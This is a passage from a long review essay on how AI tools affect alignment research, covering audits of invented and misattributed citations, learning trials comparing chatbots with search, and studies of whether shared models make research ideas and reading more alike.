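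The closest evidence on AI tools comes from the OpenScholar and Zyskind studies, in which systems often cited real papers for claims the papers did not support. Both studies examined machine-written answers, and many writers would correct some of these errors before publishing.

People misattributed claims long before they had language models. Denny and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of computing education papers, which found that authors sometimes described the conclusions of cited works inaccurately. A count of misattributed citations in 2026 would therefore need a baseline from before ChatGPT, as Zhao and colleagues' count of invented references did. Without one, auditors could blame language models for errors that people were already making.

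In Zyskind's follow-up check, the systems rejected 87% of the wrong claims and about 6% of the correct ones, which gives some idea of how an automatic support checker might perform. If 10% of a paper's citations were misattributed, about 61% of the flags from a checker with those rates would be right, falling to about 23% if only 2% were misattributed. Both percentages are much higher than those for invented references, because misattribution is probably more common. But Zyskind tested only one kind of claim, and a checker could do worse on a long argument.

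The hardest cases in alignment writing may be citations of a post for a position that its writer only described or later abandoned. A checker that searched for matching sentences would find the position in the text and approve the citation.

### Penalties

Some venues now punish authors for invented references. NeurIPS treats them as grounds for rejecting a paper or revoking its acceptance, and ICLR has a similar policy, according to Shmatko and colleagues. *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*, published by The Decoder, reports that arXiv has introduced its first sanctions for AI-related errors. Badalova and Mayr cite a 2026 *Nature* news article with a headline about an arXiv ban on researchers who use invented references. The organizers of ACL 2026 issued a statement on desk rejection (rejection without full review).

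Medical publishers had done much less. They had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team finished its audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*.

Sakai and colleagues argue against immediate penalties because an author may have copied a false entry from Google Scholar or a reference manager, and a fabricated reference does not prove that a model wrote the paper. They would rather have conferences agree on preventive measures and give authors a tool to use before submission. In a commentary on Topaz's audit, the physicians Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara take a stricter view and hold authors responsible for the whole manuscript, including its references.

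These positions are compatible if venues treat a flag as a reason to ask the author for the source. An author who copied a bad entry can usually correct it, as the one in GPTZero's list did, but someone who relied on a nonexistent paper cannot. Automatic rejection would be much riskier given the false-alarm rates, and it would probably most affect papers that cite unusual sources. It would also do nothing about misattributed citations, and an author under pressure to avoid invented references might attach a real paper without reading it.

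### What is missing for alignment

None of the large audits gives an overall rate for alignment papers. Zhao and colleagues compare broad fields and arXiv subfields, and Topaz's team looked only at medicine and biology. Sakai and colleagues come closest because they sort the main EMNLP 2025 papers by research area. But the safety papers at one NLP conference would be a small and unrepresentative sample of alignment research.

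Applying the computer science results to alignment conference papers is reasonable. If the 1% rate at NeurIPS held for the 999 safety papers that the conference analysis counted for 2026, about 10 of them would contain an invented reference. At the EMNLP rate of 3.7%, about 37 would. The true number could be higher, because much of the growth in safety papers comes from newcomers, and authors with few earlier papers had more invented references in every collection that Zhao and colleagues studied.

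The audits offer almost no guidance on forum posts. Zhao and colleagues' software removed references to blog posts before looking for invented ones, Topaz's team needed references with PubMed identifiers, and Sakai and colleagues kept only references that mentioned arXiv or ACL venues. All three checks would miss a citation to an invented Alignment Forum post, even in an otherwise ordinary paper. Posts on the forum also don't go through the checks that a conference might run, though readers can report errors in the comments, as the member of AE Studio's group did for the Shallow Review.

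A small audit of alignment papers would take little work. Checking 200 recent papers with 45 references each would cover 9,000 references. If the software left 1.54% unmatched, as it did for Zhao and colleagues before the Google Scholar search, a person would have to look up about 140 titles, which might take 12 hours. At arXiv's estimated rate, about 35 of them would be fabricated. The auditors would have to keep the blog posts that other audits discarded and search for them on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They could then choose 100 references that passed and compare each source with the claim it is cited for, which would give the field its first estimate of misattribution.

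## Experiments on what readers learn from AI summaries

An AI summary can be accurate and correctly cited and still teach its reader little. To measure what people learn, researchers have randomly assigned some participants to use a language model and others to use a search engine or no AI, then compared what each group could write or answer. None of these trials focused on alignment. The closest one involved reviewers of machine-learning papers but did not test how well they understood the papers.

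### Chatbot answers against web search

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants. People looked up a topic with either ChatGPT or Google, then wrote advice about it for a friend and rated how much they had learned.

People who did their research with a chatbot reported shallower knowledge and wrote less informative advice than people who used web search. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) describes one experiment in which 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had done their research. They found the chatbot users' advice less helpful, informative and trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

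According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers gave both groups the same facts in some experiments to rule out the possibility that the chatbot had supplied worse ones, and the chatbot users still learned less deeply. Melumad and Yun attribute this to effort, because people who work from links have to choose pages, compare them and combine the information themselves, and a finished summary removes that work.

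The researchers judged depth from participants' own reports, human ratings and software that analyzed the texts. These measures are less direct than a test with right answers, because someone can know a subject well and still write short, lazy advice. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants had little reason to do better, since their payment did not depend on the quality of their advice.

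An earlier trial used a task closer to research. Stadler, Bannert and Sailer (2024), in *Cognitive ease at a cost*, randomly assigned 91 university students to ChatGPT-3.5 or Google and asked them to make and justify a recommendation about nanoparticles in sunscreen. The ChatGPT users found the work less demanding but went into less depth.

### Learning a programming library with an assistant

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 software developers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Tamkin works at Anthropic, and Shen did the research in the company's fellows program. Each developer had up to 35 minutes for two short programming tasks. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, to test what they had learned.

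The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to Anthropic. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is nearer to 15 percentage points than 17. It expresses the size of the effect as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap by the typical spread of the scores:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Here *d* was 0.738. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen developer without AI would outscore a randomly chosen developer with AI about 70% of the time. Developers with AI finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

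The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin believe this is how they learned.

The researchers also watched screen recordings of the developers who had the assistant, and sorted them by how they used it.

| Way of using the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
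|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it debug or check code again and again | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

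The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the developers who had no assistant. So asking for explanations may have protected learning, but there is little sign that it taught people more than working alone. The 86% comes from only two people.

The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more skilled. Researchers could settle this by randomly assigning some participants to ask for explanations and others to request finished code.

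A person reading an alignment paper can similarly accept a summary, or ask why the method should work and what would make it fail. Nobody has shown that the coding results carry over to reading. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* also notes that the study covered a one-hour task with a chat window, and that agents, which need less human involvement, could harm learning more.

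### Trials in which AI help raised scores

Other trials have found that students learn more with AI. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomized trials, combines 12 studies of personalized learning aids built on language models, with 955 participants in all. The aids raised knowledge scores by 0.53 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.94).

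The reviewers rate the certainty of this result as very low because results varied so much between studies. Their 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new study would fall, runs from −0.81 to 1.88. A medical school that adopted such an aid could see its students learn much more or noticeably less. *The calculator analogy*, a paper on good habits for using language models, describes four large meta-analyses from 2025 that were also positive overall, with important caveats.

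The trials' results may conflict because AI text replaced the original material in some and supplemented it in others. Melumad and Yun's chatbot users read an answer instead of web pages. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which all the participants watched a video. Some also got an AI-written summary or an AI-made mind map, and both groups did better on an immediate test than people who got neither. In another study in the review, adding AI summaries or pictures to a story improved scores on a test after reading.

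Results also depend on whether people still have the tool during the test. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that AI assistance can repeatedly improve people's work on a task while their later unassisted ability stays flat or falls, depending on how the interaction is designed. A student who writes a better literature review with a chatbot has not necessarily learned more about the literature. An unaided test given right after the lesson also doesn't measure what the student will remember a month later.

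### Reviewers at a machine-learning conference

Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a large trial with reviewers at ICML 2026, reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*. Some reviewers could not use language models at all. Others could use them to understand papers and related work and to polish their own writing, but not to judge the papers.

The researchers randomly assigned one of the two rules to each of 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either. They compared reviews of the 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group. Average scores differed between the groups by 0.002 points on a six-point scale, and reviewers' confidence by 0.004 points on a five-point scale. Reviewers who could use a model wrote about 199 more characters.

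If a model's explanations gave reviewers a false sense of understanding, their confidence might have risen, and it did not. But many reviewers broke the ban. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of those under it admitted using a model, compared with 91.5% of those who had permission. A rough correction divides the effect of permission by the difference in use:

effect of use ≈ effect of permission / (0.915 − 0.225)

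The confidence interval for the effect of permission on confidence has an upper limit of 0.072 points, so the effect of use could be as high as 0.10 points, which is still small. The 0.10 figure assumes that the survey's rates of use apply to the randomized reviewers. Software that detects AI-written text found a gap of only 13 percentage points between the two groups' reviews. If the true difference in use were that small, the upper limit for the effect of use would be about 0.56 points, and the trial could have missed a substantial rise in confidence.

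Understanding the paper was one of the most common uses in the survey, at 66.5%. But the trial provides little evidence about comprehension, because a reviewer can give a sensible score after misunderstanding part of a paper. Reviewers also know their subject far better than newcomers do, so they are more likely to notice a poor explanation.

### Whether readers open the sources

Readers who open the cited works can recover some of what a summary leaves out. Melumad and Yun tested an AI tool that showed live web links beside its answers. Melumad writes in ScienceAlert that people who had read the answer were not motivated to open the sources.

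Links can even make an answer more convincing to people who do not check them. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran an experiment with 4,927 US adults, using answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some participants saw answers with reference links and others saw them without. The links raised both trust in the answer and willingness to share it, and invented or broken links raised them as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education.

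People who trusted AI search more also clicked more but spent less time evaluating the results, so a click is weak evidence that someone has checked a claim.

Researchers may be more careful than the general public. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 258,935 queries to two of Ai2's literature tools, Paper Finder and a tool that answers questions with cited reports. Users engaged more deeply with the citations as they gained experience, but by one of the paper's counts, fewer than one in ten made ten or more queries, so most never became experienced.

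The median session with the question-answering tool lasted eight minutes, and the tool took about two minutes to write a report. That leaves roughly six minutes to read several sections and check any sources, although the logs may not include time spent reading a paper in another tab.

The researchers also measure the share of reports from which a user opened at least one paper. They treat this as a sign of satisfaction, because people who open papers are more likely to return. This measure doesn't show whether the user compared the paper with the claim that cited it.

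Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, studied everyday browsing and found signs that people who use language models explore the web more widely. This is an association and may arise because curious people are more likely to use language models.

### Three illusions of understanding

Readers who learn little from a summary can read more, but only if they realize how little they learned. *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (Messeri and Crockett, 2024) argues that AI tools can give scientists the illusion that they know more than they do, and describes three kinds of this illusion.

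People under the illusion of explanatory depth believe they understand something more deeply than they do. For example, a newcomer might read a chatbot's summary of deceptive alignment and feel able to explain it, but have no answer when a colleague asks why further training would not remove the model's hidden goal.

**Exploratory breadth.** Scientists believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. Someone choosing an alignment project with an AI agent might consider only failures that have public benchmarks, because the agent can measure progress on them. They could then conclude that these failures make up the whole field and overlook problems that nobody has found a good test for yet.

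People can mistake an AI tool for an objective source, believing that it has no point of view or that it represents every one. A reader might ask Stampy how dangerous advanced AI is and take the answer as the field's neutral judgment. But Stampy's dataset gives too much weight to existential risk, according to the dataset's card.

Only the illusion of explanatory depth has direct experimental support. Messeri and Crockett cite an experiment in which people felt they understood a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it. In other studies, people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew.

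Researchers can measure this illusion by asking people to estimate their score before a test:

overestimate = expected score − actual score

The newer learning experiments did not report this difference, and their indirect evidence is mixed. Shen and Tamkin's developers rated their own learning lower when they had the assistant, and Melumad and Yun's chatbot users reported shallower knowledge, so both groups seem to have noticed at least part of the loss in learning. But people who rate their own knowledge lower than others rate theirs can still overestimate it, for example by expecting 60% on a quiz and getting 50%.

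*More polished, not necessarily more learned*, a paper on language models in higher education, describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported becoming more mentally engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional study methods. Students who feel more engaged might see no reason to change how they study.

The other two illusions remain conjectures. Messeri and Crockett support them with arguments from the history and philosophy of science and with evidence that diverse teams solve problems better, but not with experiments on people using AI tools. Studies of whole literatures can test whether research is narrowing, but not whether researchers notice the narrowing.

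Participants in Li and Aral's experiment trusted the same information less when they believed AI had produced it. This is some evidence against one assumption behind the illusion of objectivity, that people readily trust AI. But college graduates, people with experience in technology industries and frequent users of AI trusted AI-generated information more than other participants, and alignment researchers often belong to all three groups.

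### An experiment on newcomers to alignment

The trials that found losses mostly used short tasks and people with no lasting need for the knowledge. They also used older models, such as ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Newer models may make fewer errors, but that alone may not improve learning, because Melumad and Yun found shallower learning even when both groups had the same facts. An assistant that asked its users questions might do better.

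A trial using alignment research could recruit people starting an introductory course and randomly assign them to four groups with equal study time. One group would read the original texts, the second would read only AI summaries, and the third would read the summaries and then the originals. The fourth would have an AI assistant and instructions to ask it for explanations. The texts should include both an experimental paper and a forum post that argues without data, because summaries may work better for one than the other.

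| What to measure | How |
|---|---|
| Understanding | A test without AI, a month later, in which readers explain an argument, find a flaw in a new proposal and predict the result of a changed experiment |
| Memory for conditions | Questions about when a finding would not hold |
| Illusion of depth | Each reader's estimate of their score before the test |
| Checking of sources | Logs of the works opened, plus a few planted claims that the cited works do not support |
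| Breadth | The rival approaches and objections that readers can name unprompted |
| Cost | All the time spent, including later rereading |

Researchers could plant false claims in the summaries to see which readers check the sources. Logs record only that a reader opened a page, but a reader who reports that the source does not support a claim has clearly checked it. The researchers would need to correct the false claims afterwards.

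For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs approximately:

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect as large as the one Shen and Tamkin found would take about 29 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 175 per group, or 700 across the four groups, which is a lot of newcomers for a small field. Having each person study several texts, with a different method for each, would reduce the number needed.

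A test of what readers learned about alignment would be harder to grade than a programming quiz, because experts disagree about whether some alignment arguments are sound. A test that rewarded one side's conclusion would partly measure agreement with the graders. Experimenters could avoid this by asking readers to state each side's best argument and having researchers from each side grade the account of their own position.

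## Studies of whether shared AI tools make research more alike

Tests of individual readers cannot show whether a field's work is becoming more alike, because the field can lose variety while each of its members does better work. Researchers have looked for this loss of variety in whole sets of short stories, research ideas and scientific papers, but apparently not yet in alignment writing.

### What can become alike

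| Level | What becomes alike | Invented example | What researchers can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The works people find and cite | Ten newcomers ask a chatbot about flattery, and all get the same six papers | The number of different works that the whole group cites |
| Framing | The questions people ask and what they accept as an answer | All ten decide that the field needs a benchmark for flattery | The distance between embeddings of their plans |
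| Wording | Vocabulary and sentence patterns | All ten abstracts use the same stock phrases | The share of words that models favor more than people do |

People who read the same few papers may still disagree about them, and an assistant that edits everyone's drafts may make their writing sound alike even if they read very different things. Similar wording is the easiest effect to notice and probably the least harmful. It is more serious if researchers come to frame problems the same way, because a young field may not yet have found its most important questions.

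### Measuring sameness

One way to measure sameness is to compute an embedding for each text and average the distances between all the pairs. For *n* texts with embeddings *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the mean distance is:

D = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|

The sum covers each pair once, and a smaller D means the texts are more alike. Suppose four newcomers each write a plan for studying flattery in chatbots, first alone and then with the same AI assistant. An expert rates every plan out of 10. Each embedding in this example has only two numbers.

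| Plan | Embedding alone | Rating alone | Embedding with assistant | Rating with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count flattering replies in real conversations | (0, 0) | 5 | (1, 0.75) | 7 |
| Look for flattery inside the network | (4, 0) | 4 | (3, 0.75) | 7 |
| Interview people whom a chatbot flattered | (0, 3) | 6 | (1, 2.25) | 7 |
| Change the human ratings used in training | (4, 3) | 5 | (3, 2.25) | 8 |

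The assistant improves all four newcomers' plans, raising the average rating from 5 to 7.25. But it has suggested a benchmark and a similar list of experiments to each of them, so the mean distance between the plans falls from 4 to 2. Someone who wanted to fund four different approaches to the problem might be no better off.

Embeddings also respond to style, as they did in Kirchner and colleagues' map of the field, so D can fall just because an assistant gives every plan the same headings. Researchers could first have a model restate each plan in plain words, but this might also make the plans more alike.

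### Experiments on stories and research proposals

In an early experiment, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*) asked people to write very short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Readers found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. These stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI ideas.

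Scientists have more reason than volunteer storytellers to avoid resembling one another, because journals and conferences reward new findings, so evidence on research proposals is more relevant. *Priced Guidance* (Wen, Ma and Liang, 2026) describes a 2024 study involving more than 100 researchers in language processing. Language models' proposals could get higher ratings for novelty than people's, but the study also found that the models' ideas were limited in variety. Follow-up work found that the models' ideas held up less well once someone tried to carry them out.

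### How close models come to ideas that researchers later had

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could come up with the main ideas of papers published after the models were trained. The chance of a model producing one particular idea is too small to measure by asking repeatedly, so they measured how much help a model needed to reach it.

1. One model, the generator, asks a multiple-choice question about the hidden paper and gives a probability to each possible answer.
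2. Another model, the guide, has a summary of the paper and picks an answer.
3. The generator pays a price of −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to that answer. An answer it expected is cheap, and a surprising one is expensive.
4. The questions continue until the generator submits an idea that a third model judges to be essentially the same as the paper's.

In their illustration, the generator gives "computer vision" a probability of 0.30 as the paper's field, so that answer takes 1.74 bits to specify. The generator reaches the right idea after three answers totaling 7.38 bits.

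The total price *K* sets a lower limit on the chance that the same generator would have found the idea with no guide, choosing its own answers at random according to its probabilities. The chance of choosing the same answers is the product of their probabilities, which equals 2 to the power of minus the price. Averaged over guided runs, this gives:

P(idea without help) ≥ E[2^−*K*]

A price of 7.38 bits corresponds to a chance of at least about 1 in 167.

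The test covered 87 deep-learning papers from May to September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest median of any single model, at 69.9 bits, which corresponds to a chance of about 9 in 10²². The medians for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were 70.4 and 71.6 bits. These figures measure how unlikely a model is to reach one particular idea, so they do not show that the models lack good ideas of their own.

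Some of the experiment's results bear on whether the models' ideas resemble one another, though it did not measure this. Choosing at random among Fable, Opus and Astra lowered the median number of bits needed to 55.8, which raises the lower limit on the chance of success by a factor of about 18,000. In an earlier test on 40 other papers, combining two runs of Opus lowered the median only from 72.4 to 70.2 bits. The comparison is rough because the papers and the number of runs differed, but it suggests that different models, whether or not they come from the same developer, reach different ideas easily. For one paper on testing video generators, Opus needed 32.9 bits and Astra needed 98.6.

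A single model may explore a narrow range of ideas. Wen and colleagues noticed in transcripts that OpenAI's models tended to repeat known facts and consider few alternatives. Asking Astra for eight candidate ideas at a time instead of one lowered the median number of bits it needed to find the right research direction from 63.7 to 53.1, but barely changed the number it needed to find the full idea.

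Most of the help supplied missing concepts. In Opus's successful runs, an idea took 72.2 bits of help on average, and keywords accounted for 43.7 of them. The guide sometimes had to reveal a word's first two letters before Opus could suggest it. A team that took its project ideas straight from a model would therefore be unlikely to encounter many of the concepts that made these papers distinctive unless it sampled a huge number of ideas.

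GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote the experiment's tree of 3,035 deep-learning topics, and every generator began by working down it. Its branches include alignment topics such as deceptive alignment, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise systems that may outperform them) and corrigibility (whether people can correct a system or shut it down). Sharing one tree could steer several models toward the same framing, though the guide could stop at a broad heading when no narrower one fitted.

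Although alignment is on the list, the experiment does not test alignment ideas specifically, because Wen and colleagues used the most popular paper of each day on Hugging Face, and few of the titles concern safety. One safety paper, a framework for the safety of AI agents, took 101.9 bits to reach with Fable, 88.2 with Opus and 80.8 with Astra, all well above the models' medians. A single paper cannot establish that alignment ideas are harder for models to reach.

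### Narrower topics in papers that use AI

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024, later accepted by *Nature*) is the largest study of whole literatures, covering 41.3 million papers published in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Software trained to recognize AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 of these papers, or 0.75%, as using AI.

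The researchers computed an embedding of 768 numbers for each paper with a newer version of SPECTER, the model behind the 2022 map of alignment research. They then drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from a field and measured the "knowledge extent" of each sample, which is the distance from the sample's average, *m*, to its most distant paper:

KE = max |*x*ᵢ − *m*|

They repeated this 1,000 times for each field. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

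Knowledge extent depends on the most distant paper, so it can miss sameness among the rest. Suppose three of the four newcomers had written identical plans at (4, 3) while the first kept the plan at (0, 0). The mean distance between plans would fall from 4 to 2.5, but the knowledge extent would rise from 2.5 to 3.75. Hao and colleagues also calculated entropy, which is lower when papers crowd into a few topics. Entropy was lower for AI papers too, so a few unusual papers probably don't explain the result.

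The 4.63% comes from comparing two groups of papers, and AI papers were under 1% of the total. The abstract presents it as a shrinking of the range of topics that scientists study. Science as a whole would cover fewer topics only if AI work drew people away from other topics. That may be happening, but the comparison does not show it.

Hao and colleagues investigated why AI papers cluster. Topics with more available data attracted more AI work, while a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding had almost no relation to how much it attracted. They compare this to searching under a lamp post. Public benchmarks could have a similar effect in alignment research.

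They also measured whether papers that build on the same work cite each other. If *n* papers cite an original and *k* citations connect those papers, their engagement is:

EG = 2*k* / (*n*(*n* − 1))

Papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same comparable paper. In a group of ten papers, which can have at most 45 such connections, that would mean about seven instead of nine. The researchers argue that this leads to overlapping work by people who are unaware of each other. Among papers citing the same original, the most similar pairs without a citation between them were much closer in topic than the most similar pairs with one. But there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, which by itself makes a very close pair more likely. One result points the other way, since the papers citing any one AI paper covered slightly more ground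 (3.46%) than those citing a comparable paper.

This study provides little evidence about literature tools. The AI papers it examined mostly used methods such as image recognition to analyze data, and large language models only recently became common among them. If a biologist used a chatbot to choose a topic and didn't mention it, the study's software would have counted the paper as one without AI. The study also excludes computer science, where most alignment papers belong. Its results since 2023 agree with the earlier ones, but the researchers call the newer results preliminary.

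### More varied reading by people who use language models

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues studied language model use in 2.1 million preprints on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN from January 2018 to June 2024. They compared the words in each abstract with those GPT-3.5 used when it rewrote older abstracts, and counted an author as a language model user from their first abstract that looked machine-assisted.

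After adopting the tools, users posted 36% more papers on arXiv, 53% more on bioRxiv and 60% more on SSRN than similar authors who had not adopted them. The increase was largest for scholars with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv, perhaps because help with English saves them the most effort.

To study reading, the researchers used Microsoft's release of an AI chat tool in its Bing search engine in February 2023. They had records of 246 million views and downloads on arXiv, including the search engine that had sent each reader. They compared the change among Bing's readers with the change among Google's over the same period:

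effect = (Bing after − Bing before) − (Google after − Google before)

Subtracting Google's change removes trends that affected both groups, such as a general rise in new papers. Bing's readers opened books 26.3% more often than expected from this comparison. The papers they opened were about two months newer at the median and had fewer citations.

Reference lists changed in the same direction. Authors who had adopted language models were 11.9% more likely to cite books, and the works they cited were about four and a half months newer and had a 2.3% lower citation impact. The change in book citations was not statistically significant on SSRN. These small shifts are evidence against the worry that AI tools send everyone to the same famous papers.

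Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not causal. People who adopt language models may already have been changing how they work, and the detection software misses anyone who edits a machine's draft heavily. The team counted only citations that it could confirm as real, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026), an article from a chemical engineers' society. That leaves out invented references, which tend to credit prominent scholars. The data end before research agents became common, and the researchers warn that newer tools could strengthen or reverse the effects.

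The study's findings on wording are less reassuring. The software works only because models favor some words more than people do, and this shared vocabulary makes papers slightly more alike. Polished writing has also become a worse guide to quality. More complex abstracts went with a higher chance of reaching a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI help, but a lower chance among papers with them. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024 showed the same reversal.

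### Whether the studies really conflict

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) appears to add a third answer. It reports that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and on citations, but that the benefit depended strongly on how researchers adopted AI. Novelty and citations were high where researchers had adapted AI to their own field's needs.

| Study | What counts as using AI | What the researchers compared | Result |
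|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | AI methods mentioned in the title or abstract | Spread of topics across samples of papers | Narrower for AI papers |
| Kusumegi and colleagues | Signs of a language model in the abstract, or arriving from Bing | Format, age and citations of the works each person read or cited | More books, newer and less-cited works |
| *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* | Research that adopts AI | Novelty and citations of papers | Higher, depending on the form of adoption |

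These results can all be true at once. A paper can combine ideas in a new way and still resemble many other papers that use the same data, and an author can read more widely while choosing a more crowded topic.

Even the finding about wider reading doesn't show whether reading has become more alike. Suppose four researchers each cite three papers. They all cite the same famous paper, which has 1,000 citations, and each cites two others, with 100 citations apiece, that nobody else in the group cites. Together they cite nine different works. They then switch to a shared assistant, which recommends the same three overlooked papers, with 50 citations each, to everyone.

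The average cited work now has 50 citations instead of 400, so by the measure Kusumegi's team used, the researchers have moved away from the famous papers. But as a group they cite three works instead of nine. Counting the different works cited by equal-sized groups of users and non-users would capture this overlap, which the team's measures of format, age and citation count miss.

### Which papers models prefer to cite

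Experiments on the models themselves have found that they favor well-known work. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba and colleagues (2024) removed the references from passages in machine-learning papers and asked models to suggest what the passages should cite. The models chose much as human authors do, but favored highly cited papers more strongly. This bias remained after the researchers accounted for the papers' age, venue, title length and number of authors.

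A slightly stronger lean can matter if authors accept the suggestions. Suppose the chance of suggesting a paper is proportional to its citation count *c* raised to a power *a*:

chance ∝ *c*^*a*

With *a* = 1, a paper with 1,000 citations gets ten times as many suggestions as a paper with 100 citations. With *a* = 1.2, it gets about sixteen times as many. The new citations then widen the gap for the next round. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of any model's behavior.

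This finding probably differs from the Bing results because Algaba's models had to answer from memory, and models recall famous papers most easily. Bing's chat tool could search, and a search can find an obscure paper if its text matches the question. A search tool can still favor highly cited papers by design, as Paper Finder does by giving them extra weight.

### The case that a few models could narrow alignment research

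Alignment is a small field, and some of the companies that make the most widely used models also have alignment teams with their own research agendas. If most researchers ask the same few models what to read and what to work on, the field could gradually come to see its problems as those companies do. Some steps in this argument have better evidence than others.

| Step in the argument | What supports it | What is missing |
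|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers rely on the same few models | Claude read the papers for Corm's database, wrote Longterm Wiki and ran Chen and colleagues' agents | A survey of which models researchers use to find and choose work |
| The models favor certain works and ideas | The experiments on citations and short stories | A test on alignment writing |
| A model favors its maker's view of alignment | Nothing direct | A comparison of models from several companies |
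| The field is small enough for this to matter | The very few papers on control and model organisms in the conference analysis | The same counts for forum posts and reports |

The argument depends mostly on the claim that models favor their makers' views, which remains a conjecture. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) show one way this could happen. As part of Anthropic's fellowship program, they built a test of whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 work out a question that could have prompted each of 93 proposals by people in the program. They added some questions of their own, and Claude wrote new proposals in answer to the questions.

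The test's questions came largely from one company's program, and one company's model wrote the answers. If developers trained models to do well on such a test, the models could learn that program's idea of a good question along with its standards of quality. Nothing suggests that the researchers meant to favor Anthropic's interests.

The results also show why letting models choose projects now would be risky. Experienced safety researchers compared the proposals, and Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which they expected people to agree. They estimate that another researcher would make the same choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choices 60% of the time, and most models scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points either way.

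The models seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals written for different questions. A judge with this bias would rate a proposal lower for challenging the question, which is one way a framing could become entrenched.

Some evidence counts against the worry that shared AI tools make research more alike. *Priced Guidance* found a gain from combining three models, which suggests that models differ in the ideas they reach most easily, so a researcher who consults several gets more variety. Readers who used Bing moved toward newer and less familiar work. Newcomers from outside the dedicated community also bring other habits and sources. However, models could still favor similar ideas, because different companies train them on much of the same public text.

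Another reply is that the field was never very varied. A few authors wrote a large share of the early work, and many researchers published on one forum. A newcomer who asks a chatbot may see more viewpoints than one who reads only the forum's recommended posts. This is plausible but depends on which sources the chatbot searches.

Some agreement is also desirable. Shared terms make a literature easier to search, and Hao and colleagues accept that overlapping work can help scientists replicate results and turn them into solid solutions. People also influence each other without AI. In Baig's study, researchers agreed 53% of the time before discussing the proposals with a partner, and 68% of the time afterwards on the judgments they felt strongly about. These figures compare people from separate discussions, so the increase probably reflects clearer thinking and fewer misreadings as well as social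 pressure.

To test whether models favor their makers' views, researchers could repeatedly ask models from several companies to list the most important open problems in alignment, then measure how closely each list matches each company's published agenda. Companies that publish a lot will influence every model, so a model should count as biased toward its maker only if its lists match that agenda more closely than rival models' lists do.

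### LessWrong's rules on text by language models

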